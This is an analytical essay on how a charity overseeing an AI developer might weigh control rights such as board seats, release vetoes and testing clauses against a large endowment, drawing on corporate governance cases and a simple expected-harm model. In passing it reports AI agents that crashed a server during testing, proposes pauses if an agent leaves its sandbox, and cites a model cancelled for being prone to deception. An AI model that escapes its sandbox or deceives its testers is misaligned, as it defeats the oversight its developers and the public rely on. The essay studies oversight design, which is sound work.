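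Gaps like this can also deter the charity from investing in the first place. Suppose it could spend $40 million on a testing team that is useful only with access to this developer's models, and the tests would be worth $60 million to its mission. Once the team exists, the developer points out that the contract doesn't cover the new agent and asks for payment. The charity has already spent the $40 million, so it would pay up to $60 million for access. If they settle on half of that, the charity will have spent $70 million in total on tests worth $60 million. A charity that expects this won't hire the team. If it had owned the right to test whatever the developer built, it could have hired the team and come out $20 million ahead.

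Broad wording can close some of these gaps, so a named right is still useful, but it is more useful to a charity that also has a say over whatever the wording misses. The OpenAI Foundation has both. A charity that had kept only an approval right over releases would depend entirely on how well its lawyers had drafted that right.

### A board seat for $30 million

A board seat avoids some of the trouble with contracts because a director can vote on problems that nobody foresaw. In March 2017, Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, announced a three-year, $30 million grant to OpenAI (Open Philanthropy, 2017). Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and oversee its safety and governance work jointly with another director.

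OpenAI had asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed the larger arrangement in response. Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership, not from how OpenAI used the money. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and argue for alignment research and serious analysis of future policy problems.

The $30 million grant was equal to more than a fifth of the $137 million in cash gifts that OpenAI raised as a nonprofit. By early 2018, according to OpenAI, Karnofsky was one of four directors, alongside Brockman, Sutskever and Altman. The grant now looks like a very low price for a quarter of the board's votes.

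It is less clear that the money bought the seat. A participant in the forum discussion *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat* recalled Altman's attitude as closer to a friendly invitation than an offer to sell the seat. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, argued that OpenAI mainly gained the endorsement of a funder known for worrying about AI risk. Personal ties may have helped too. Open Philanthropy disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, advised it and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. A charity without that reputation or those ties might not have received a seat for the same $30 million.

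The seat's effect is also hard to establish. The same forum participant credited Karnofsky with getting OpenAI's leaders to spend time on safety and governance, but said it was hard to prove what one director had changed. While he was on the board, OpenAI created its for-profit subsidiary and took $1 billion from Microsoft. The public doesn't know what Karnofsky said or how he voted on either decision, and nobody seems to have credited the seat with delaying a model. Open Philanthropy had planned to ask whether the partnership had led to "concrete differences in OpenAI's activities", but does not appear to have published an answer.

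Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021, after his wife, Daniela Amodei, co-founded Anthropic. Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the board the same year and later voted to dismiss Altman. If the grant helped Toner get her seat, her vote may have been its largest effect, though the dismissal did not turn out as the board had hoped.

Nobody could repeat the purchase at OpenAI now. A donor would have needed nearly $27 billion to supply the same fraction of the $122 billion that OpenAI raised in March 2026, and still would not have received a vote on the board, because the Foundation appoints every director. Anthropic's investors can't buy a board seat either.

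A donor might do better with a new developer, but those have become expensive too. Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence, raised $1 billion within months of its founding in 2024. The Fortune article *Harvard Law* (Gioino, 2026) reports that neither Sutskever nor Mira Murati, another former OpenAI executive who started a developer, gave a mission body power over investors. Both had seen what happened at OpenAI in November 2023, and investors were eager to fund them without such a body.

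### Ben & Jerry's independent board

When the consumer-goods company Unilever bought the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to let an independent board protect the brand's social mission. In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, Fried and Reiter (2026) say they know of only two other companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, where people who don't answer to investors can override them for a mission sharply at odds with profit.

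The independent directors held nine of eleven seats and chose their own successors. They looked after the social mission, controlled the company's donations, and could stop the chief executive from licensing the brand in ways that damaged its integrity. Unilever appointed the chief executive and ran the finances and operations. It also held the residual rights, meaning primary responsibility for anything the agreement had not given to the board.

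The arrangement lasted two decades without an open fight. The board says that in 2008 it persuaded Unilever to keep a Vermont factory open. Then in July 2021, Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied West Bank and would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. The board had instigated the announcement over Unilever's objections. Against the board's wishes, the chief executive added a sentence saying the brand would stay in Israel.

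At least six American states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities. Unilever's market value fell by almost $10 billion in a short time, although the company had also just published disappointing results. In June 2022 Unilever settled a lawsuit by giving the licensee the Israeli business outright, with rights to the brand's Hebrew and Arabic names. The settlement let the licensee sell the ice cream indefinitely, although the licence the board had tried to end would have run out six months later.

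The board sued on July 5, after the transfer had closed. The merger agreement stated that a breach would cause irreparable damage and that Ben & Jerry's would be entitled to a court order. But in August a federal judge refused to grant one because the board had not shown irreparable harm.

The two sides settled that December. Unilever promised, among other things, $5 million for human rights groups that the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, would select. Her choices needed Unilever's approval, but Unilever could not unreasonably withhold it. Unilever rejected her first choices, and in March 2024 an arbitrator found the refusal reasonable. The board sued again in November 2024 over the payments and statements on Gaza that it said Unilever had blocked.

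Unilever moved its ice-cream brands into a separate company, Magnum, in 2025. During the move, a retroactive nine-year term limit was added to Ben & Jerry's bylaws, which made Mittal and two other independent directors ineligible. The remaining independent directors resigned instead of signing Magnum's code of conduct. Unilever has defended the changes as a lawful use of the governance rules, according to BakeryandSnacks' *Ben & Jerry’s and Unilever’s court battle enters a decisive phase* (2026).

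On August 21, 2026, Judge Kevin Castel dismissed seven of the lawsuit's ten claims and part of an eighth (Claims Journal, *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism*, 2026). The independent directors may still challenge the new eligibility rules and sue on their own behalf over missed payments. But Castel held that the board's powers "do not include the right to sue" for the company (Inklebarger, *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry’s claims against Unilever*, 2026). The right to a court order belonged to Ben & Jerry's, whose owner was the opposing party.

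Five days later the company named three new independent directors and said it would replace the charitable foundation it had funded for decades. Co-founder Ben Cohen said the company had appointed the directors improperly (Wells-Spackman, 2026, *Ben & Jerry’s legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*). A spokesperson said the appointments followed the merger agreement.

### Too much power or too little

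Fried and Reiter conclude that such boards cause "double trouble" because they harm investors and also achieve the opposite of what they intend. They see the same pattern in OpenAI's dismissal of Altman, after which several safety-minded researchers left. They note that Fried was an expert witness in an arbitration related to one of the Ben & Jerry's disputes.

The warning to investors is fair, though it rests on two cases. For a charity deciding which rights to keep, the lesson is nearly the opposite. The Ben & Jerry's board could make an announcement that cost Unilever a great deal, but it lacked the power to carry it out. Being able to object to a licence didn't let it stop Unilever from handing over the whole Israeli business. The more the board's decisions cost Unilever, the more reason Unilever had to find a way around them.

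OpenAI's Foundation is better protected in two ways. It chooses the company's directors, whereas Unilever chose Ben & Jerry's chief executive. And the safety committee belongs to the Foundation, so the company can't remove members by changing its own bylaws. Fried and Reiter also expect the committee's veto could apply to many decisions, because so many AI projects raise safety questions. But they doubt the present directors will use their powers in ways that seriously hurt investors, partly because key engineers could take an abandoned project elsewhere.

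An endowment would have protected the Ben & Jerry's Foundation's funding, though it would not have given anyone a say over the ice cream business. The foundation received about $5 million a year from Ben & Jerry's and worked in the company's offices. Unilever stopped the payments in 2025 after an audit reported conflicts of interest and weak financial controls. The foundation had to leave the building in July 2026 and plans to suspend operations at the end of the year unless it wins in court, according to Vermont Business Magazine's *Ben & Jerry's Foundation suspends operations after funding cutoff by Unilever/Magnum* (2026). An endowment of $100 million paying out 5% a year would have replaced the lost income, so the parent company could not have closed the foundation by withholding payments.

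### DeepMind's ethics board

DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, had a strong bargaining position when Google bought it in 2014 for a reported £400 million. Its founders got Google to promise not to use their technology for military purposes and to set up an ethics board. The Economist's magazine 1843 reported in 2019 that an agreement signed before the sale gave this board control of any AGI that DeepMind created.

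Google never published its members' names, and outsiders saw little sign that the board did anything. DeepMind's founders then spent years negotiating for a more independent legal structure, similar to one that nonprofits use. They argued that a single company should not control such powerful technology. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that the talks had ended without agreement and that a panel of mostly senior Google executives would review DeepMind's work for ethical problems. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI research group.

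The founders could have refused to sell in 2014, but seven years later they were employees asking their employer to give up control of a very valuable division. Apart from threatening to resign, as OpenAI's staff did in 2023, they had little leverage over Google. No charity or public official seems to have been a party to the original agreement, so nobody outside the company could enforce it. A seller who wants oversight has to get the details in writing before the sale, including who sits on the board and what happens if it never meets.

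DeepMind's founders may still have gained influence that no contract gave them. One of them, Demis Hassabis, now runs Google's main AI laboratory and takes part in decisions about its most capable models. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, he has real authority without formal authority, and he keeps it only as long as Google wants him in the job.

### Conditions on the Gates Foundation's money

The Gates Foundation has much more experience of buying promises from companies. When it pays for work on a drug or vaccine, it asks for "global access", meaning that people in poor countries must be able to get the product at an affordable price. It has both given drug companies grants and invested in them on these terms.

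The foundation's investment contracts typically give it two remedies besides suing. If a company breaks its promise, the foundation can require it to buy back the foundation's shares or find another buyer. The foundation may also have a licence that lets it arrange for someone else to make the product for poor countries. The licence is more useful because patients can get the medicine even if the company refuses to cooperate.

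Some of these deals have worked well. In 2013 the foundation and other funders guaranteed sales of 27 million of Bayer's contraceptive implants over six years, and Bayer cut the price from $18 to $8.50 each. Bayer earned less on each implant but was sure of its sales, so it had little reason to resist the terms later.

The promises were weaker in situations the contract did not cover. In September 2019, a few months before the pandemic, the foundation invested $55 million in BioNTech, a German company, to support research on HIV and tuberculosis. The following year BioNTech and Pfizer developed one of the first covid vaccines, and rich countries bought most of the early doses. The foundation's agreement, which was about HIV and tuberculosis, apparently gave it no way to direct those doses elsewhere.

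A company can also license one component and keep control of another. The drug maker GSK licensed a promising tuberculosis vaccine to a research institute that the Gates Foundation funds. ProPublica reported in 2023 that GSK had kept control of the adjuvant, an ingredient that strengthens the body's response and that the vaccine needs to work well. The institute depends on GSK for the adjuvant, which GSK has supplied for trials.

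AI developers are harder to bind in this way. BioNTech was a fairly small company when the foundation invested, whereas the leading AI developers can turn down a donor's conditions and find other investors within weeks. The foundation's best remedy, a licence, also wouldn't stop a company from releasing a dangerous model. A licence lets a charity do something that a company won't, such as make a cheap vaccine, but having its own copy of the model wouldn't let it block the release.

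Conditions can influence a developer when enough money depends on them, as with SoftBank's investment in OpenAI. But most other investors also wanted what SoftBank wanted. If a charity asked for slower releases, most of those investors would pay to avoid them.

### Votes without most of the wealth

A charity can sell most of its financial stake and keep the votes, instead of keeping a few named decisions. Three well-known companies separate votes from financial stakes.

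| Company | Who controls the votes | Share of votes | That body's share of the capital | Who holds most of the capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Novo Nordisk** | Novo Nordisk Foundation, through a holding company | About 77% | About 28% | Other investors |
| **Bosch** | An industrial trust | About 93% | Almost none | A charitable foundation with about 94% and no votes |
| **Patagonia** | Patagonia Purpose Trust | 100% | 2% | Holdfast Collective, an environmental nonprofit, with 98% and no votes |

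In 2025 the Novo Nordisk Foundation used its votes to change the board of Novo Nordisk, the Danish maker of the weight-loss drug Wegovy. The company had lost more than half of its market value since its peak the year before, and the foundation wanted to replace more directors than the board proposed. On October 21 the company announced that its chair and six other directors would leave. Shareholders elected replacements on November 14, and the foundation's chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, also became chair of the company's board.

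A charitable foundation with little more than a quarter of a large company's capital replaced most of its independent directors in 24 days. No shareholder campaign could have done this without the foundation's support. But 24 days is slow for stopping a release, and it might have taken longer if the directors had put up a long fight.

The foundation was also trying to make the company more successful. Fried and Reiter argue that its mission aligns closely with other investors' interests, because its research grants depend on the company's profits. They therefore expect much milder conflicts at Novo Nordisk than at OpenAI, where the mission could require giving up a very profitable product. Bosch and Patagonia are even weaker evidence about such conflicts, since neither has outside investors seeking a return. If the body that holds Patagonia's votes gives up profit for the environment, the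 main loser is a nonprofit with similar aims.

The Bosch foundation, like the Ford Foundation in its early decades, receives dividends but has no say in the company. That suits a charity that funds health and education. The industrial trust has control but receives no dividends, so it can run the company for the long term without worrying about a grant budget.

Founders or their heirs gave all three bodies their votes, and the Novo Nordisk Foundation's rules require it to keep its majority. A charity with $100 billion could not buy such a position unless the owners wanted to sell. The structure is much more promising for a charity that already controls a developer. Investors bought Anthropic's shares despite getting almost no influence, so a charity could probably sell a large financial stake in a successful developer and keep the votes. A charity that still has both the stake and the votes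 often doesn't have to choose between money and control.

### What a release clause would need

If a charity can keep only one right over a developer, it should write that right with these failures in mind.

Such a right needs a trigger that the developer can't avoid by reinterpreting it. OpenAI and Microsoft had this problem with a contract under which Microsoft would lose some rights once OpenAI had achieved AGI. They disagreed for years about what the term meant, which no test could settle, and in October 2025 they agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any announcement that AGI had been achieved. A clause that covers only "releases" would miss use inside the company, and would have missed the Hugging Face attack, which happened during testing. A threshold based on computing power would also gradually fail as developers learn to get the same abilities with less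 computing power. It would be safer to list several triggers, any one of which is enough, and to let an outside panel settle doubtful cases.

The clause should also cover transfers, so that anyone who receives the model takes on the same duty. Unilever got around a veto over licensing by giving away the business, and a developer might similarly let a partner or subsidiary release the model.

The charity then needs access to the model, the test results and the staff who produced them, well before launch. METR had ten days with the finished Claude Opus 5.5, which is enough to find some problems but not to check whether the developer has fixed them. Both sides need deadlines. Otherwise, a developer could send the evidence the night before a launch, or the charity could delay a harmless model for a year by not answering.

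Someone the developer doesn't control must be entitled to sue. The charity should be a party to the contract in its own name, and the developer shouldn't be able to cut off its money for lawyers. A second enforcer, such as an attorney general, would help if the charity's board became too friendly with the company. California has this role in OpenAI's restructuring agreements.

A general duty to the public is a poor substitute for a specific right. In July 2026 Delaware's Court of Chancery dismissed every claim against the directors of MPower Financing, a public benefit corporation that lends to students, in a dispute over a change of control. According to Reed Smith's *Decision of first impression*, the court relied on a statutory protection for directors who balance competing interests. Fried and Reiter describe this protection as covering any informed and disinterested decision that at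 least one person of sound judgment would approve. A director who released a risky model after reading a safety report could probably meet that standard.

The remedy is the hardest part, because courts are slow. The Ben & Jerry's board waited about seven weeks for a judge to refuse an emergency order. Suing for money afterwards is little better. If a month's delay would cost a developer $4 billion in revenue, a $500 million penalty would not deter it from launching on time. American courts also often refuse to enforce a penalty far larger than the loss it is supposed to cover, and the charity would struggle to prove its own loss, since the public suffers most of the harm.

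The clause should therefore make waiting the default. The steps might look like this:

1. The developer gives 45 days' notice of a release or of wide use inside the company, and provides access on the same day.
2. The charity has 30 days to approve, ask for safeguards or object. If it doesn't answer, the developer may go ahead.
3. If the charity objects, the model stays back while a panel chosen in advance hears both sides and decides within 15 days.
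4. If the developer launches anyway, the charity can go straight to court for an order to withdraw the model, with the panel's decision as evidence.

With these illustrative periods, an objection would delay a launch by at most 15 days beyond the review period unless the panel agreed with the charity. A developer might accept that for a modest sum, particularly if it expected to win most disputes. It would want much more for a clause that let the charity block a launch permanently, which is closer to the power OpenAI's safety committee already has.

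A developer cannot withdraw a model's weights once it has published them, so for such models the clause would have to stop the launch. For example, the cloud company that runs the model could agree not to make it available to customers until it received the charity's approval or the panel's decision. This would work only if the developer had no other computers to use and the cloud company was not a major investor in the launch.

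Forty-five days' notice would have been useless in July 2026, when OpenAI restarted its tests three days after its agents had crashed a server. A clause on testing has to make the developer stop automatically after a listed event, such as an agent leaving its sandbox, and resume only when the charity's staff have seen the evidence and agreed. The charity would need people on call at weekends, which it can easily afford. The developer would also have to report the event truthfully, which the clause can require but not guarantee.

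## Calculating when money would be enough

It is hard to say how much money would replace a veto over releases, because money and a veto have no common unit. One way to compare a veto with a $100 billion endowment is to estimate the share of the expected harm from AI that each would avert. Expected harm is the damage a disaster would do, multiplied by its probability. The inputs below are guesses, meant mainly to show what the answer depends on.

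### The two formulas

Control averts harm only if several things happen in turn, so its share is a product:

*q* × *a* × *w* × *k*

- *q* is the chance that a decisive disagreement arises, in which managers want to release a dangerous model and a well-informed oversight body would want to stop them.
- *a* is the chance that the oversight body learns of the danger in time.
- *w* is the chance that its intervention prevails.
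- *k* is the share of the harm that the world then avoids, although rivals may release similar models.

The share that money averts is:

*G* × (1 − e^(−*M*/*m*))

*M* is the sum the charity spends, and *G* is the most that any amount of spending could achieve. The last input, *m*, sets how fast returns diminish. The first *m* dollars achieve about 63% of *G*, the next *m* dollars achieve about 63% of what remains, and so on. The economist Charles Jones uses a curve of the same shape for a whole country's spending in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025).

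If control averts a share *C*, the sum of money that averts the same share is −*m* × ln(1 − *C*/*G*). Such a sum exists only when *C* is smaller than *G*.

### A worked example

Suppose *q* is 0.3, *a* and *w* are both 0.5, and *k* is 0.2. Control then averts 1.5% of the expected harm. Suppose also that money could avert at most 2%, and that *m* is $20 billion. To match control, the charity has to achieve three-quarters of that maximum, which takes about $28 billion. On these numbers, the $30 billion or so that OpenAI's nonprofit expected in December 2024 would have been just enough, if it had been cash and the nonprofit had spent all of it on AI safety.

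Now suppose that rivals matter less and *k* is 0.4. Control then averts 3%, while no amount of money can avert more than 2%. Anyone who claims that "no price is enough" therefore has to argue that the most money can achieve is less than what control achieves.

Above a certain point, the size of the endowment hardly matters. In the example, spending $60 billion averts 1.9% of the harm and spending $167 billion averts 2.0%. The extra $107 billion would change the charity's decision only if control averted between 1.9% and 2.0% of the harm.

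### Evidence for the inputs

A veto adds nothing when managers would hold a model back anyway, and such cases lower *q*. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that the model had done badly on alignment tests and was more prone to deception than earlier models. If managers decided this alone, they did what a cautious charity would have wanted. But the test results were apparently clear, and managers and a charity are more likely to disagree when the results are ambiguous and the model is valuable.

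Testimony in the Musk lawsuit suggests that *a* could be well below one. Futurism's *Under Oath* reports that Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, said under oath that Altman had wrongly told her the legal team had cleared a model to skip an internal safety board. The evidence on *w* is mixed. The Safety and Security Committee's delays apparently met no resistance, but Altman was reinstated after the board dismissed him.

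*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) provides a theoretical estimate that bears on *k*. It models three developers that race towards very powerful AI and share the risk of catastrophe. With its illustrative inputs, the chance of catastrophe is 75% if all three race and 6% if a common rule slows them all. If only one developer followed the rule and the other two kept racing at full speed, the chance would be about 61%, nearly a fifth lower than if all three raced. In the model, the rivals would also slow down somewhat, so *k* would be higher than 0.2. However, the model describes much slower research over several years, not one delayed release.

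*G* and *m* are the hardest to estimate. If the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI is 10%, the first $1 billion in the worked example lowers that chance by about 0.01 percentage points. In the forum discussion *How many EA 2021 USDs would you trade off* (2021), the researcher Linch was comfortable paying about $100 million for that much risk reduction but leaned against paying $1 billion. Linch later called the figures off-the-cuff and thought the true cost was more likely to be higher than lower.

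In *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, NunoSempere (2026) estimated that the same reduction costs between $1.8 million and $1.25 billion. The estimate divides what AI safety researchers have cost by a guess at how much risk they have removed, from 0.01% to 2%. If the first dollars in the example bought reductions at the low end of that range, about $50 million would match control, and at the high end it would take about $35 billion. Nobody can run a randomised trial to narrow the range. NunoSempere also warned that the community's overall effect might have been harmful, because people close to it helped to start DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.

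Money may still be an expensive substitute for control even if spending could eventually remove much of the risk. Jones's baseline assumes that spending could eventually remove half of the risk, but that a full year's GDP would remove only a quarter. On those figures, averting 1.5% of the harm would take about 4.4% of a year's American GDP, or roughly $1.3 trillion.

Developers may also respond to better safety research by moving faster. In Gan's model, making safety research 25% more productive would have cut the risk from 75% to 63% if developers had kept the same pace. But they sped up, so the risk fell only to 66%. Across the cases Gan tried, speeding up cancelled 26–34% of the gain. If the 2% ceiling ignores this effect, the true ceiling is between 1.3% and 1.5%. That is slightly below what control averts, so with this correction alone, no amount of money would be enough, whereas the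 uncorrected estimate was $28 billion.

### Changing one input at a time

| Change from the worked example | Control averts | Sum that matches it |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 1.5% | $28 billion |
| **A captured board seldom prevails** (*w* falls from 0.5 to 0.1) | 0.3% | $3 billion |
| **Managers are more cautious** (*q* falls from 0.3 to 0.1) | 0.5% | $6 billion |
| **The board hears a little more** (*a* rises from 0.5 to 0.6) | 1.8% | $46 billion |
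| **Rivals matter less** (*k* rises from 0.2 to 0.4) | 3.0% | None |
| **Returns come more slowly** (*m* doubles to $40 billion) | 1.5% | $55 billion |
| **Money can do slightly less** (*G* falls from 2% to 1.6%) | 1.5% | $55 billion |
| **Money can do more** (*G* rises from 2% to 4%) | 1.5% | $9 billion |

The case for selling control is strongest when directors almost always give way to managers, because a few billion dollars spent well would then do more than the directors' votes. But the same directors would negotiate the sale and might then choose the grants, so the money would do more good if people who do not depend on the company controlled it.

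A higher *m* raises the price in proportion but can never make it infinite. Whether the price is infinite depends only on how *C* compares with *G*. In the example, the price would become infinite if *a* rose from a half to two-thirds.

### Slow payouts and short deadlines

The charity must spend the $28 billion before the decisive release, and its endowment may need to be far larger. The next table shows how large the endowment would need to be if the charity spends a fixed percentage of its remaining money each year and its investments do not grow.

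| Spent each year | One year before the release | Three years | Ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1%** | $2.8 trillion | $930 billion | $290 billion |
| **5%** | $550 billion | $190 billion | $69 billion |
| **35%** | $79 billion | $38 billion | $28 billion |

The OpenAI Foundation has been committing roughly 1% of its assets a year. Over three years, that would come to about $5 billion and avert 0.4% of the harm, less than a third of what control averts. In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, Cook and Corlouer (2022) tentatively concluded that funders worried about AI should together spend at least 5% of their capital each year, and in some cases up to 35%. They estimated that these funders were spending no more than 3%.

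A charity could instead wait until the danger is obvious and then spend everything. Cook and Corlouer allow for this with a "fire alarm" shortly before AGI arrives. But late money buys less research. In Gan's model, a year of safety research at the normal rate cuts the danger at every later stage by about 64%, and three-quarters of the danger comes in the last three months of an 18-month race, so research that starts then has little time to help. A short deadline therefore lowers *G* as well as the amount spent. If *G* falls to 1.5% or less, even a charity that spent its whole endowment at once could not match control.

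A long wait makes money more valuable relative to control, because the charity has time to train researchers and its control may weaken as friendly directors leave or rivals catch up.

### Why some of both can beat either alone

Money and control can each make the other more effective, although the example has so far treated them as alternatives. Suppose a charity keeps control and spends $50 million a year for ten years on its own experts and lawyers. The experts raise *a* from 0.5 to 0.8, and better preparation for a confrontation raises *w* from 0.5 to 0.7. Control then averts 3.4% of the harm instead of 1.5%. The same $500 million in grants would have averted only 0.05%.

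Money spent on monitoring might also raise *k*. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that agree to develop AI at a safe pace but cannot immediately tell if the other is cheating. If the safe pace is 40% of full speed, a firm that cheats for six months before its rival notices gains a lead of 3.6 months. If the rival notices after one month, the lead is less than three weeks. A charity could pay for embedded evaluators like METR's to help firms detect cheating sooner, which would make it less risky for the charity's own company to offer to slow down.

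Control raises *G* because a charity that controls a developer can give the researchers it funds access to unreleased models and can direct the company's computing power. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a single developer that moves computing power from customers to safety research, mostly early on. In the model, this lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. This effect is much larger than any in the worked example, though the model leaves out rivals, who would reduce it. The formula for control counts only vetoes, so it leaves this benefit out.

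In the table below, the charities that keep control have $5 billion, perhaps from selling shares without giving up their special voting rights. They spend $500 million on staff and the rest on grants. Their better access raises *G* to 2.5%.

| Charity | Averted by control | Averted by grants | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Control and no money** | 1.5% | None | 1.5% |
| **$30 billion and no control** | None | 1.6% | 1.6% |
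| **Control and $5 billion** | 3.4% | 0.5% | 3.9% |
| **Control, $5 billion and a captured board** | 0.5% | 0.5% | 1.0% |

The charity with control and $5 billion does more than twice as much as the one with $30 billion, and nearly twice as much as any sum could do without control. In the last row, staff still raise *a* to 0.8, but *w* stays at 0.1 because the directors will not act on what they learn. That charity would do better to take the $30 billion, provided somebody independent spent it.

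### What the calculation leaves out

The formula for control assumes that the oversight body correctly identifies dangerous models. Sensible people disagree about which models are dangerous, and stopping the wrong one could let a less careful rival take the lead. If a quarter of the interventions each caused as much harm as each of the others prevented, control would avert only half as much harm as the formula gives, and about $9 billion would be enough to match it.

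An oversight body could also misuse its power. For example, its directors could delay a model until the company did them a favour. Jackson argues that a private company should not decide whether its own potentially dangerous product is released. Much the same objection applies to a private charity, since the public elects neither.

The formulas count harm averted but not the benefits that users lose while they wait for a model. In Gan's single-developer example, customers lose the equivalent of about two months of services because of the extra safety research. A full comparison would subtract losses like these from the value of control, and any similar losses from the value of the grants.

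Money can also do good that has nothing to do with AI. If control averts 3% of the harm and money at most 2%, and the harm is a 10% chance of killing all eight billion people alive today, the missing 1% amounts to eight million lives on average. NunoSempere uses about $5,000 as the lowest cost of saving a life through global health work. At that price, $40 billion on top of the AI safety budget would save as many people, although the cheapest opportunities would run out long before the charity had spent it all. The sum would have to be far larger if we also count the future generations that extinction would prevent.
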